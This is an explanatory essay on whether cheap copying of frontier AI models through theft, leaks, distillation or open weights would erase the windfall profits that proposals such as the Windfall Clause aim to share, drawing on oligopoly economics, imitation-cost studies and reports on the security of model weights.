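# Would Cheap Copying of Advanced AI Leave No Windfall to Share?

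## What would be shared, and why might cheap copying leave nothing to share?

In debates about artificial intelligence, a windfall is a profit so large that only an economically transformative AI could produce it. No company has earned one, but several proposals would fix in advance how the public would share in it, whether through a binding promise by the company, a tax, a public fund or some other scheme. The copying objection to these proposals is that if thieves, rivals or volunteers can cheaply reproduce a capable AI system, AI will become an ordinary cheap good, no company that builds it will grow extremely rich, and there will be no windfall to share.

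### Models, weights and copies

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In training, a developer (a company that trains models) passes huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs improve. This takes large numbers of specialised chips, scarce researchers and a great deal of money, but the developer bears the cost only once for each model. Inference means running the finished model to get answers, and it uses computing power every time.

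A model's weights are a computer file, so anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model without repeating the training. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but the new holder still has to pay for inference, the computing that produces each answer.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability at the time. Some developers keep their models' weights on their own machines and sell only the answers. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, prefer the phrase "open spectrum AI" to the usual "open source AI" because systems can be free and public to different degrees. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* lists weights, training data, code and documentation as components that a firm may open or withhold. The weights matter most for the copying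 objection because they are enough to put a working rival on the market.

A competitor may also not need the file. It can use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Or it can be a fast follower, which trains its own model from scratch and matches the frontier some months later at lower cost. For the objection to work, "copy" has to cover all of these and mean any adequate substitute, however it was obtained. The original developer's lead time is the period between the first release of a capability and the arrival of such a substitute.

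### The Windfall Clause

The windfall clause is the sharing arrangement most exposed to the objection, and also one of the most fully worked out. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe traced the phrase to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but were unsure whether company directors could lawfully agree to it, and O'Keefe took up that question as an intern there in 2018. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues later published a full proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (2020).

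Under the proposal, an AI firm voluntarily signs a binding contract to donate part of any windfall, well before it has a serious prospect of one. O'Keefe and colleagues define a firm broadly, as an entity that "builds or utilizes" AI systems capable of generating windfall profits, or tries to, though they concentrate on private companies. Profit means income before income taxes. They use 1% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, as an indicative threshold for a windfall. They chose a relative measure because a sum that looks extraordinary today might look modest in a much larger economy.

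A shorter conference paper with the same title, by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), defines the windfall by its cause instead, as profits that a firm could not earn without fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. The two definitions mostly cover the same cases. Under both, transformative AI produces a windfall only if some firm earns the profits.

The money would go to a distributor, the other party to the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors without choosing among them. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would have expert managers make grants to the projects that most improve human welfare. A Windfall Trust would hold the money for all living people as equal beneficiaries. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals.

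How much a signatory owes depends on the Windfall Function, a schedule that works like income tax brackets. The 2020 report presents its version as an illustration, not a firm proposal.

| Band of the signatory's annual profit, as a share of GWP | Rate on the profit within that band |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

In their worked example, which uses 2010 dollars, a signatory earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when gross world product (GWP) is forecast to be $268 trillion. The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion of profit (0.1% of GWP). It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, up to the 1% mark, which is $24.12 billion. It owes 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit.

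About 95% of that payment comes from profit above the 1% mark. Anything that reduces this top portion reduces the donation by a much larger percentage than it reduces total profit, so the Clause is very sensitive to competition. O'Keefe and colleagues found that in 2018 only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, reached the second band, with profits of about 0.13% of GWP, and they knew of no firm in history that would have reached the third.

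Their first reason for thinking a firm might get there was that AI research was already concentrated in a small number of companies with exceptional access to talent, data and computing power. They added that AI might be a natural global oligopoly, an industry that tends towards one or a few dominant firms unless somebody intervenes. Digital industries often develop this way because a product costs a lot to develop but little to supply to each extra customer, so the firm with the most customers can spread its development costs most thinly. In many of these industries, each new user also makes the product more valuable to the others. General-purpose AI could add to this tendency, because if a model can apply what it learns in one field to another, a company active in many fields gets more out of its data than a specialist does.

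They did not treat this as settled, and noted that machine abilities might prove hard to transfer between fields, which would produce many separate monopolies instead of a global one. In an endnote, they allowed that better algorithms could make massive private datasets unnecessary, and that "perhaps all that will be needed will be a connection to the Internet". That remark is close to one premise of the copying objection, but they drew no conclusion from it about windfalls.

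A low marginal cost gives a company a wide margin on every sale while it is the only supplier, but once several companies can supply the product, competition can push the price down toward that cost. The case for concentrated profits therefore depends on something that keeps competitors out. Because the weights themselves are so easy to duplicate, that barrier has to come from data, talent and computing power.

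O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that a company might sign because the expected cost is low. They suppose that a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and would then owe $488.12 billion a year forever. Discounted at 10% a year, those payments are worth about $65 billion, so with a 1% chance of owing them, the expected cost is roughly $649 million. That is some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave that year. The low expected cost matters to their legal case because American courts judge a director's decision by how it looked at the time.

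Fear of copying would lower the figure further. A company convinced that rivals will soon reproduce whatever it builds gives up almost nothing by signing, and might sign for the goodwill alone. O'Keefe and colleagues concede a similar point, that a firm's willingness to sign should be evidence that it is not close to a windfall.

Other arrangements can draw on other sources. A tax on profits draws on the same source as the Clause, but governments can also tax sales, land or incomes, wherever the gains appear. A public fund draws on the returns to assets it holds, such as shares in AI companies. Shared ownership draws on the companies' value by giving citizens or a charity a stake in them. Shared access draws on no money, because people receive use of the systems. A universal basic income, often listed with these, is a way to pay out money and needs one of the others to raise it.

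### The copying objection in steps

Set out as an argument, the objection has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Soon after a developer builds a system that could earn a windfall, others obtain an adequate substitute at a small fraction of the original cost.
2. Competition among the suppliers then pushes the price down to about the cost of supplying an answer, so that the developer earns no extreme profit.
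3. The sharing arrangement takes its money from the developer's profit and from nowhere else.
4. Therefore the sharing arrangement pays nothing, or next to nothing.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the second premise combines two claims: that the price of an answer falls to cost, and that the developer therefore earns no extreme profit. Let *p* be the price of an answer, *c* the marginal cost of supplying it, *q* the number of answers sold in a year and *F* the year's spending on training, research and staff. The developer's profit from selling answers is (*p* − *c*) × *q* − *F*. In the example's $268 trillion economy, a windfall requires this profit to reach $2.68 trillion. If competition drives *p* down to *c*, the first term is zero and the developer loses *F*. But this formula covers only the profit from selling answers. The second claim follows from the first only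 if the developer also has no other large source of income and no cost advantage over the copyists.

In its extreme form, the objection also undermines itself, because investors who were sure they would lose *F* would stop paying for frontier models, and there would be no new ones to copy. The objection is more plausible in a moderate form, in which developers earn enough to keep going but far too little to reach 1% of GWP.

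Premise 1 is false if developers keep their weights secure, if distilled models turn out much weaker than their originals, or if catching up takes years and a comparable budget. It may also be false because the original developer keeps improving its model. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster, so a perfect copy of last year's model might be worth little compared with this year's. How soon copies arrive also matters, because the Windfall Function applies to each year's profit separately. A developer whose lead lasted a single extraordinarily profitable year would owe a donation for that year even if copies eliminated its profit margin in the next.

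The premise about competition assumes that AI becomes a commodity, a product that buyers treat as the same whoever sells it. It fails if only a few companies can supply answers in quantity and none wants to start a price war. It also fails if customers stay with the original for its complementary assets, the things besides the model that a firm needs to earn money from it, such as computing capacity, finished products and a reputation for reliability. Scarce chips could also keep the price of answers well above the cost of electricity, but the extra income would go to the owners of the chips. Economists call this income a rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep a resource in its current use. A developer would collect the rent if it owned its chips, but not if it leased them at the market price.

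Premise 3 is the one that people can make false on purpose, because it depends on how the arrangement is designed. It is true if only model developers have signed the Clause. But the 2020 report defines a firm more broadly, so a manufacturer or bank that had signed would owe its share if it used cheap AI to earn more than 1% of GWP. Taxes and public funds can reach further because they don't require anyone to sign.

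Even if all three premises hold, the public may still gain. When the price of a useful thing falls to its cost, the people who use it keep the difference between what it is worth to them and what they pay. In *Introducing "AI Benefits"*, O'Keefe gives the Internet as an example of an innovation whose creators "likely captured very little of the benefits that flow from it", yet most people would not say the public missed out on those benefits. O'Keefe also points out that businesses respond to what customers are willing to pay, so a product that would greatly improve poor people's lives may attract less investment than a trivial one for rich people. The market would bring cheap AI to a great many people, but not in proportion to need, and someone who had lost a wage to it could find low prices a poor substitute for an income.

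### Replies to neighbouring objections

O'Keefe and colleagues answer many objections in the 2020 report, but they never discuss stolen, leaked, imitated or openly released models, even in the endnotes. In the conference paper, they address only the objections that governments should simply tax the windfall and that firms will find a way round their commitments. Neither text contains the full argument that cheap copying would make the promise empty, though some of the replies are relevant to it.

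The closest objection that O'Keefe and colleagues consider is that the Clause "will never be triggered". They respond that the Clause is meant to operate only in certain circumstances, that AI's transformative nature makes profits large enough to trigger it possible, that later drafts can adjust the thresholds, and that other policies should deal with cases in which no windfall occurs. This is a reasonable defence of the contract, which, like fire insurance, can be worth having even if it is never triggered.

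This argument is a weaker defence of one benefit the report claims for the Clause, that knowing it is in place could reassure people who fear for their livelihoods, even if a windfall is very unlikely. Job losses do not depend on how much developers earn. If anything, cheap copies would spread automation faster, and workers could lose their incomes even if no firm's profits came near 1% of GWP. The report acknowledges in its footnotes that unemployment may come without a windfall. The Clause would then pay nothing to the people it had reassured, because its payments depend on developers' profits.

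In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe also granted that the gains might spread over so many firms that no single one earned a windfall, even though the industry as a whole did. O'Keefe added that the Clause could perhaps be modified for such cases, but didn't say how. In this scenario the industry still makes large profits, but no firm earns enough to reach the Clause's threshold. The copying objection is more severe because, if it is right, competition would eliminate the profits.

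O'Keefe and colleagues also accept as valid the concern, raised in their 2020 report, that investors will leave signatories for competitors that have made no such promise and can offer higher returns. They tentatively suggest letting signatories pay in shares instead of cash and issue new shares that rank ahead of the charity's, so that new investors lose nothing because of the promise. They admit that the project may not be worth pursuing if perverse incentives prove unavoidable. This objection also applies only if a windfall exists and has gone to a company outside the contract. Copying would not necessarily have that result, though it could if a rival that had not signed profited from a leaked model.

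Their reply on asset sales is more instructive than either. Suppose a signatory tries to escape the Clause by selling its AI to a company that has not signed. The sale price counts as profit, so the Clause applies to the proceeds, and directors who accepted less than the AI was worth would be failing their shareholders. The distributor therefore ends up with at least as much as if the firm had kept the AI. This reasoning seems sound for a sale, but it depends on the buyer paying. Someone who steals the AI or downloads its published weights gets it, or a perfect copy of it, without paying and is not bound by the Clause, so there are no proceeds for the Clause to apply to.

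*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a later essay, discusses a different problem, the lack of satisfactory legal remedies if a developer makes a windfall but breaks its promise to share it. The essay was written in the hope of fixing the proposal before firms adopt it widely.

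## How much competition does it take to remove a windfall?

The second premise of the copying objection is that competition will push the price of an AI model's answers down to about what they cost to supply. Economists have two standard models of how this might happen. A single rival is enough to eliminate the profit in one model, but leaves the industry with almost nine tenths of it in the other.

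### Price competition and quantity competition

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described the harsher case in 1883. Suppose buyers want 100 − *p* units of AI work at a price of *p* dollars a unit, and each unit costs $10 to supply. A company with no rivals earns the most by charging $55. It sells 45 units and makes $45 on each, or $2,025 in all, before paying for training and research. If a second company obtains an identical model with the same running costs, it can charge $54 and take every customer. The first can reply with $53, and undercutting remains worthwhile until the price reaches $10. At that price neither company makes money on the units it sells, so a third seller would change nothing.

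In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib imagine a similar case, a factory that could make all the ping-pong balls the world wanted. If somebody else built a second one, both owners would have to sell at marginal cost unless they illegally agreed not to compete, and neither would recover the cost of building their factory.

This result requires each seller to be able to serve the whole market. Suppose instead that each of the two AI companies has only enough chips to supply 30 units. At a price of $40, buyers want 60 units, so both companies sell everything they can produce. Neither gains by cutting its price, because it has nothing more to sell, or by raising it, because it would lose at least as much from lost sales as it gained from the higher price. Their combined profit is $1,800, or 89% of the monopoly profit.

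The two companies have reached the outcome that Antoine Augustin Cournot predicted in 1838 for a market with two sellers. In Cournot's model, firms choose how much to supply, and the price settles at the level where buyers will purchase the total. David Kreps and José Scheinkman proved in 1983 that, under certain assumptions, firms that first build capacity and then compete on price reach the same outcome.

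The calculation extends to any number of equal firms. Let buyers want *a* − *p* units at price *p*, let the marginal cost be *c*, and let each of *n* firms supply *q* units. One more unit earns a firm the margin, *p* − *c*, but lowers the price of its other *q* units by a dollar each, which costs it *q* dollars. The firm stops expanding when the gain equals the loss, so *q* = *p* − *c*. Since the price is *a* − *nq*, both *q* and the margin equal (*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1). Combined profit is therefore *n*(*a* − *c*)²/(*n* + 1)². A monopolist would earn (*a* − *c*)²/4, so the *n* firms together earn 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² of the monopoly profit.

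By this formula, two firms together earn 89% of the monopoly profit, four earn 64% and ten earn 33%. These percentages assume a straight-line demand curve. If a 1% price cut always raised sales by about 2%, the shares would be 75%, 44% and 19%. On either curve, combined profit shrinks gradually as firms enter.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Limited computing capacity is the main reason to expect something closer to Cournot's result. A thief who copies a model's weights still needs chips to run them on. If the copier in the example above can supply only five units, the original company can let it sell out and charge everyone else $52.50, which still earns the company 89% of its former profit. But the outcome depends on the combined capacity of everyone willing to run the copy. If a developer publishes the weights, any cloud company with spare machines can sell the model's answers, and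 plentiful chips would move the market back towards Bertrand's result.

A second condition is that the copier's running costs match the original company's, and they may not. If the copier's cost is $15 a unit and the original company's is $10, the original can charge just under $15 and keep every customer. It earns about $425, or 21% of the monopoly profit. A developer with better chips or more efficient software could keep a similar margin however many less efficient copiers it faced.

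The products may also differ. Goldstein and Salib point out that some users prefer one chatbot's manner or its skill at writing code, and may keep paying for two at once. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which a company builds an application on one developer's AI and learns to adapt it more cheaply with use. That experience does not carry over to a competing AI that arrives later, so the newcomer has to offer enough to make up for the loss. When this learning is strong, the original developer keeps its customer, but it charges a low fee at first to encourage use, giving up some early profit to earn more later. When learning is weak, it charges a high fee and then lets the customer go.

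An exact copy of the weights would be a greater competitive threat than the newcomer that Xu and colleagues describe, because everything a customer has learned about how the original model behaves and fails applies equally to the copy. Switching may still be inconvenient for other reasons.

Sellers may also avoid undercutting each other because they expect rivals to retaliate. Two or three large developers that watch each other's published prices could keep prices high without any agreement. Keeping prices high is much harder when dozens of companies offer the same open-weight model, because each has only a small market share to lose and could gain a large one by cutting its price.

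The number of firms depends on how cheap copying is. The profits above don't subtract the year's spending on training, research and staff. Suppose each firm's spending is a tenth of what a monopolist would earn before paying it. Under Cournot competition, each of *n* firms earns 4/(*n* + 1)² of the monopoly figure, which is enough to cover that spending with five firms in the market but not with six. If copying cuts the spending to a hundredth, the market has room for nineteen firms. An original developer that still had to spend the full tenth would start losing money when the sixth firm arrived, while the copiers would still be comfortably profitable.

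### Why the Clause loses more than the industry

The Windfall Function charges rising rates on successive bands of profit and applies to each signatory separately, so dividing a given profit among several firms moves most of it into lower bands. In their 2020 proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a signatory that earns 2% of GWP and owes 0.209% of GWP, about a tenth of its profit. The table starts from that example and applies their published brackets to markets with more firms. The figures for two or more firms are new calculations.

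| Number of equal signatories | Total owed if they divide 2% of GWP | Industry profit under Cournot competition | Total owed under Cournot competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.209% of GWP | 2% of GWP | 0.209% of GWP |
| 2 | 0.018% | 1.78% | 0.016% |
| 4 | 0.016% | 1.28% | 0.009% |
| 10 | 0.010% | 0.66% | 0% |

If four firms each earn 0.5% of GWP, each owes nothing on the first 0.1% and 1% of the remaining 0.4%, or 0.004% of GWP. Together they owe 0.016%. The industry earns as much as it did under monopoly, but the donation is 92% smaller. If competition also reduces the industry's profit to 64% of the monopoly level, each firm earns 0.32% of GWP and the four together owe about 0.009%. In the $268 trillion economy of the 2020 proposal's worked example, industry profit would then fall from $5.36 trillion under monopoly to $3.43 trillion, and the donation from $560 billion to about $24 billion.

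Most of the reduction in payments comes from the first equal rival. Two firms that split the 2% evenly each earn exactly 1%, where the 20% rate begins, so neither pays anything at that rate. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories report consolidated profits, partly to stop them from hiding earnings in subsidiaries. Competition between independent companies divides the profit in much the same way, but only redesigning the threshold, not consolidating accounts, would correct for it.

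The table also assumes that every firm has signed. If the copier hasn't, the Clause collects nothing from its share. In the two-firm Cournot case, a lone signatory earns 0.89% of GWP and owes about 0.008%. In the four-firm case, it earns 0.32% and owes about 0.002%. A weaker copier reduces the payment less. If it takes a quarter of the original 2%, the signatory still earns 1.5% of GWP and owes 0.109%, roughly half of what it would have owed without a competitor. Against the copier with chips for only five units, the signatory would keep about 1.78% of GWP and owe 0.166%, about a fifth less than without a competitor.

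O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatories of the Clause to be able to compete with firms that have not signed. Close competition helps with this but shrinks the donation. In the two-firm case, the lone signatory gives away less than 1% of its profit, which is unlikely to decide which firm wins. The donation becomes a heavy burden only for a firm that is already far ahead of its rivals.

Goldstein and Salib describe a future with far stronger competition than any in the table. They suppose that the world economy grows by 10% a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045. Four leading AI companies have automated about 6% of it and take in $10 trillion each, but competition holds their profit margins to around 1%, roughly what American grocery stores earn. Each makes a profit of $100 billion, about 0.015% of GWP, and would owe nothing under the Clause. Goldstein and Salib offer this as one possibility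 among many, and the 1% margin is an assumption. But on the same revenue, a company would need a margin of 6.7% before it owed anything, and 67% for its profits to reach 1% of GWP. A company could therefore have enormous sales and donate very little even if competition were much milder than they suppose.

### Short leads and successive leads

These comparisons assume the copies are already on the market, but the original developer has some lead time, during which it may be the only supplier. If it makes profit at an annual rate of π for a fraction *T* of a year and then makes none, its profit for the year is π*T*. To reach the 1% mark, a developer with a six-month lead must therefore make profit at an annual rate of 2% of GWP, and one with a three-month lead at 4%.

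The public also receives much less if profits only reach the mark than if they pass it. A six-month lead at the 2% rate produces a profit of 1% of GWP and a donation of 0.009%. A twelve-month lead at the same rate produces twice the profit and a donation of 0.209%, about 23 times as much. The starting date also matters, because the Windfall Function applies to each year's profits separately. If the twelve-month lead begins halfway through the accounting year, the firm earns 1% of GWP in each of two years and owes 0.018% in total, less than a tenth of what it would owe if the same lead fell within one accounting year.

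A developer that keeps improving its model can hold a series of short leads. Suppose rivals match each release after six months, but the developer releases a better model every six months. The developer then always has a lead, so *T* stays at 1 and it can earn profits all year. If it releases a new model only once a year, *T* drops to one half.

A chain of temporary leads increases what the Clause collects only if one signatory holds the lead most of the time. Goldstein and Salib count four companies that could plausibly claim to have had the world's best model at various times over two to three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. If four firms each led for a quarter of the year and earned at an annual rate of 2% of GWP while leading, each would earn 0.5% of GWP that year. The Clause would collect 0.016% of GWP in total, the same as if the four firms had shared the market all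 year.

The rate π is also likely to be lower when copies of the previous model are cheap, because customers will then pay extra only for the improvement. Suppose an older model does a job worth $100 to a customer, and anyone can supply it for $10. A new model costs the same to run, but its work is worth $115. Its developer can charge at most $25, because at any higher price the customer would do better with the old model. After the $10 running cost, the developer earns at most $15 a job. Without the older copies, it could have earned up to $105.

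Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that OpenAI could charge monopoly prices for GPT-5 only on tasks that no open-weight model could do. They put the fast followers about six months behind the frontier and conclude that any period of monopoly profit will be short. But the value of a six-month lead depends on how much models improve in that time. A developer could earn a great deal from a short lead if each new model could do a large range of work that the last one could not.

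### Evidence from earlier technologies

In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) derived equations for the profits that firms make by capturing the returns from innovation, and estimated those profits for American non-farm business and for major industries. He concluded that innovators keep only a minuscule fraction of what technological advances are worth to society. The 2004 version of the study put this share at about 2.2% from 1948 to 2001.

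A small share of a very large gain can still be a windfall. Innovators who kept 2.2% of the value of their technology would make profits of 1% of GWP if that technology were worth about 45% of GWP a year. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario, the world economy grows from about $110 trillion to $672 trillion. If AI were responsible for the whole increase and innovators kept 2.2% of it, they would earn about $12 trillion a year, or 1.8% of GWP. That would be a windfall if it went to one firm, but not if four firms shared it equally. The comparison is rough because Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average across a whole economy of innovators, most of whom have much narrower products than a general-purpose AI model. The figure could be too low for a developer that supplies every industry, or too high for one whose model anybody can copy.

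Companies have earned good returns on innovation, and so had reason to innovate, even when others received much of the benefit. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 17 industrial innovations, mostly of average or routine importance. The median return was 56% a year to society and 25% to the innovating firm. These results support the moderate form of the copying objection.

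Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first systematic measurement of imitation costs in 1981. They collected data on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Rivals had already brought out imitations of 34 of these products, and the researchers relied on the innovating firms' detailed estimates for the other 14. They counted everything an imitator had to spend to reach the market lawfully, including research, plant, equipment and the start of manufacturing and marketing.

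On average, imitation cost 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long. The cost ratio varied widely, and for about half the products it was either below 40% or above 90%. For about one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper than innovation, often because the innovator had technical know-how that its rivals lacked. Patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of only 11%, and rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Mansfield reports that innovators went ahead mainly because they expected to profit even after imitators appeared. Industries in which imitation was cheap also tended to be less concentrated, which is consistent with the calculation about the number of firms.

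An AI company that trains its own substitute resembles the imitators in this study, because it has to pay for research, equipment and a way to reach customers. Someone who steals or downloads the weights skips the research and training but still needs computing capacity and customers, so the ratio for a copied model could be far below 65%. The study left out theft, so its averages don't measure how quickly a stolen product would reach the market.

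Surveys covering many more industries found a similar pattern. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) surveyed 650 senior research managers in 130 lines of business. It asked what it would typically cost, and how long it would take, to duplicate a rival's major unpatented product well enough to significantly affect the market. The most common answer on cost was 51% to 75% of the innovator's research and development spending. The typical answer on time was one to three years in 89 of the 129 lines of business with usable replies, and less than six months in three. If AI developers catch up in about six months, they are close to the fast end of this range.

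Levin and colleagues also asked the managers to rate ways of protecting the advantage from a new product, from 1 for "not at all effective" to 7 for "very effective". Sales and service efforts averaged 5.59 and lead time 5.41. Moving quickly down the learning curve, which means cutting costs through production experience, averaged 5.09. Patents averaged 4.33 as a way to prevent duplication, and secrecy came last at 3.57. These ratings are opinions, and different people may use the scale differently. The sample also excluded companies without publicly traded securities, including many start-ups. But the ranking held up when Levin and colleagues summarised the answers in other ways.

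Secrecy scored higher for new manufacturing processes, at 4.31. According to Levin and colleagues, this is because a company can hide a process inside its factory, but customers can examine its products. An AI model that runs only on its developer's machines is a product, but it is as easy to hide as a process because customers never receive the weights. Secrecy may therefore protect such a model better than it protected most products in the survey, although a single leak could permanently end that protection.

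By the 1990s, manufacturers seemed to rely more on secrecy. In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) analysed 1,165 of the 1,478 replies to a 1994 survey of American industrial research laboratories. They asked the laboratories what percentage of their recent innovations each form of protection had been effective for, which is easier to interpret than a seven-point rating. Firms emphasised secrecy and lead time most, and in most industries they emphasised patents least. Makers of computers and communications equipment relied mainly on lead time.

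Both surveys covered manufacturing, where even a rival with the full design has to build a factory before it can sell anything. A company that copies an AI may be able to rent the computers it needs, so a leak could end a developer's lead sooner than it would have ended a manufacturer's. Cohen and colleagues also caution that their percentages count innovations without weighting them by value, so secrecy might protect only a tenth of a firm's innovations but nine tenths of their total value. A windfall would have to come from one of the most valuable innovations ever made, and a developer would presumably guard it far more closely than manufacturers guarded their ordinary products.

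## Could a frontier model be stolen or leaked?

A thief who took a frontier model's weights would have the closest possible substitute, the model itself. The leading developers probably could not stop a determined state from stealing one. But as of early December 2026, nobody has publicly established that the weights of a leading closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) have been stolen. A stolen model would also be easier to use secretly than to sell.

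### A costly training run in a small file

A model's file size depends on how many parameters, or weights, it has and how many bits each one takes to store. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 1.4 terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. Four bits is a compressed format that makes a model cheaper to run. At 16 bits per parameter, the same model would take up 5.6 terabytes, which would still fit on a few ordinary drives.

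In 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing about 2.4 times a year. A $1 billion run would work out to about $714,000 of training for each gigabyte of the 1.4-terabyte file. A thief would avoid the cost of the final run and also of the failed experiments and years of salaries that led up to it.

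The file fits easily on a disk, but copying it over a connection that carries a billion bits a second takes about three hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to ten million bits a second, copying takes 13 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice. Anthropic uses limits of this kind and requires two people to approve access to weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of that date. These limits don't protect copies stored outside the restricted network. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is becoming less common.

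### Who might steal one

Insiders already have some of the access that an outsider would need. They might act for money, under threat, for a future employer, or because they believe the model should be public. Criminals would want something to sell or hold to ransom. A rival company has the most to gain commercially, but courts can reach its property and executives. States have the widest choice of means and do not need to profit from the theft. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo lists bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and compromised suppliers among the threats, and, at the extreme, armed break-ins and military takeover.

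Protection against these thieves is usually measured against *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The report covers 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company run by one of the co-authors. Nevo and colleagues ranked attackers by their resources and defined a security level to match each rank. A developer at a given level can probably stop attackers of that rank and all weaker ones.

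| Security level | Strongest attackers it should stop | Rough limit of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
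| 5 | The most capable state agencies, on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

A $10 million operation to steal a model would cost a hundredth as much as a $1 billion training run. Theft by a state could therefore easily satisfy the first premise of the copying objection, that others obtain a substitute at a small fraction of the original cost. An operation at the top of the scale could cost as much as the training, but a government that spent that much would be very unlikely to do so to undercut anyone's prices.

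### How good is the protection?

Security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, the *Financial Times* reported on December 4, 2026. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

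Outside assessors may well miss controls that a company keeps secret, so the exact level is uncertain. On the threat from states, though, Anthropic largely agrees with them. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company introduced protections called ASL-3, a level on its own scale, not RAND's. They are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic still put sophisticated insiders and states that attack through previously unknown flaws out of scope, and it said that no frontier developer could yet stop them. Its goal in the *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, and "most" leaves room for the same exceptions.

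Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it practices itself. Its recommendations name RAND's level 4, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One reason for the gap is that strong security slows research. Rosen's list of improvements, for example, includes cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can see. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It aims to make a broad set of other security improvements by July 2027.

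Nevo argues that market forces alone will not solve the problem, although companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property. A company choosing between speed and security will consider the sales it might lose to a thief, but it has less reason to consider the harm to everyone else if a hostile government obtains the model. This matters less for a windfall than for public safety, because lost sales would also shrink the donation. The developer and the charity it has promised to pay therefore have mostly the same interest in preventing theft.

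The temptation to steal may also be growing. Anthropic expects this partly because developers are blocking other ways to learn from their models, for example by checking customers more strictly and disguising the models' reasoning. A rival that can no longer get what it wants through an ordinary account has more reason to steal the model file.

### What thieves and leakers have taken

The best-known escape of model weights was the leak of Meta's LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters. In February 2023, Meta offered the models to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and Meta could not recall the copies that followed. But Meta had not been selling access to LLaMA, and that July it released the successor, Llama 2, free for most commercial uses. So although the leak is good evidence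 that nobody can undo the spread of published weights, we can't learn much from it about how a leak affects profits.

A smaller case involved Mistral, a French developer that did sell its models. In January 2024, weights it had shared with a few early customers appeared online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an overenthusiastic employee of one of those customers. He said the model was an old one and that the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden sign of where it came from.

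In the most serious criminal case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had taken thousands of pages of confidential material about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with technology companies in China. These documents could help a rival build the systems for training and running models, but they did not include the weights of any Google model.

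On October 9, 2026, an OpenAI engineer was arrested, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot (October 2026), in *OpenAI employee arrested...*, reported that the company saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese outlet Ifeng.

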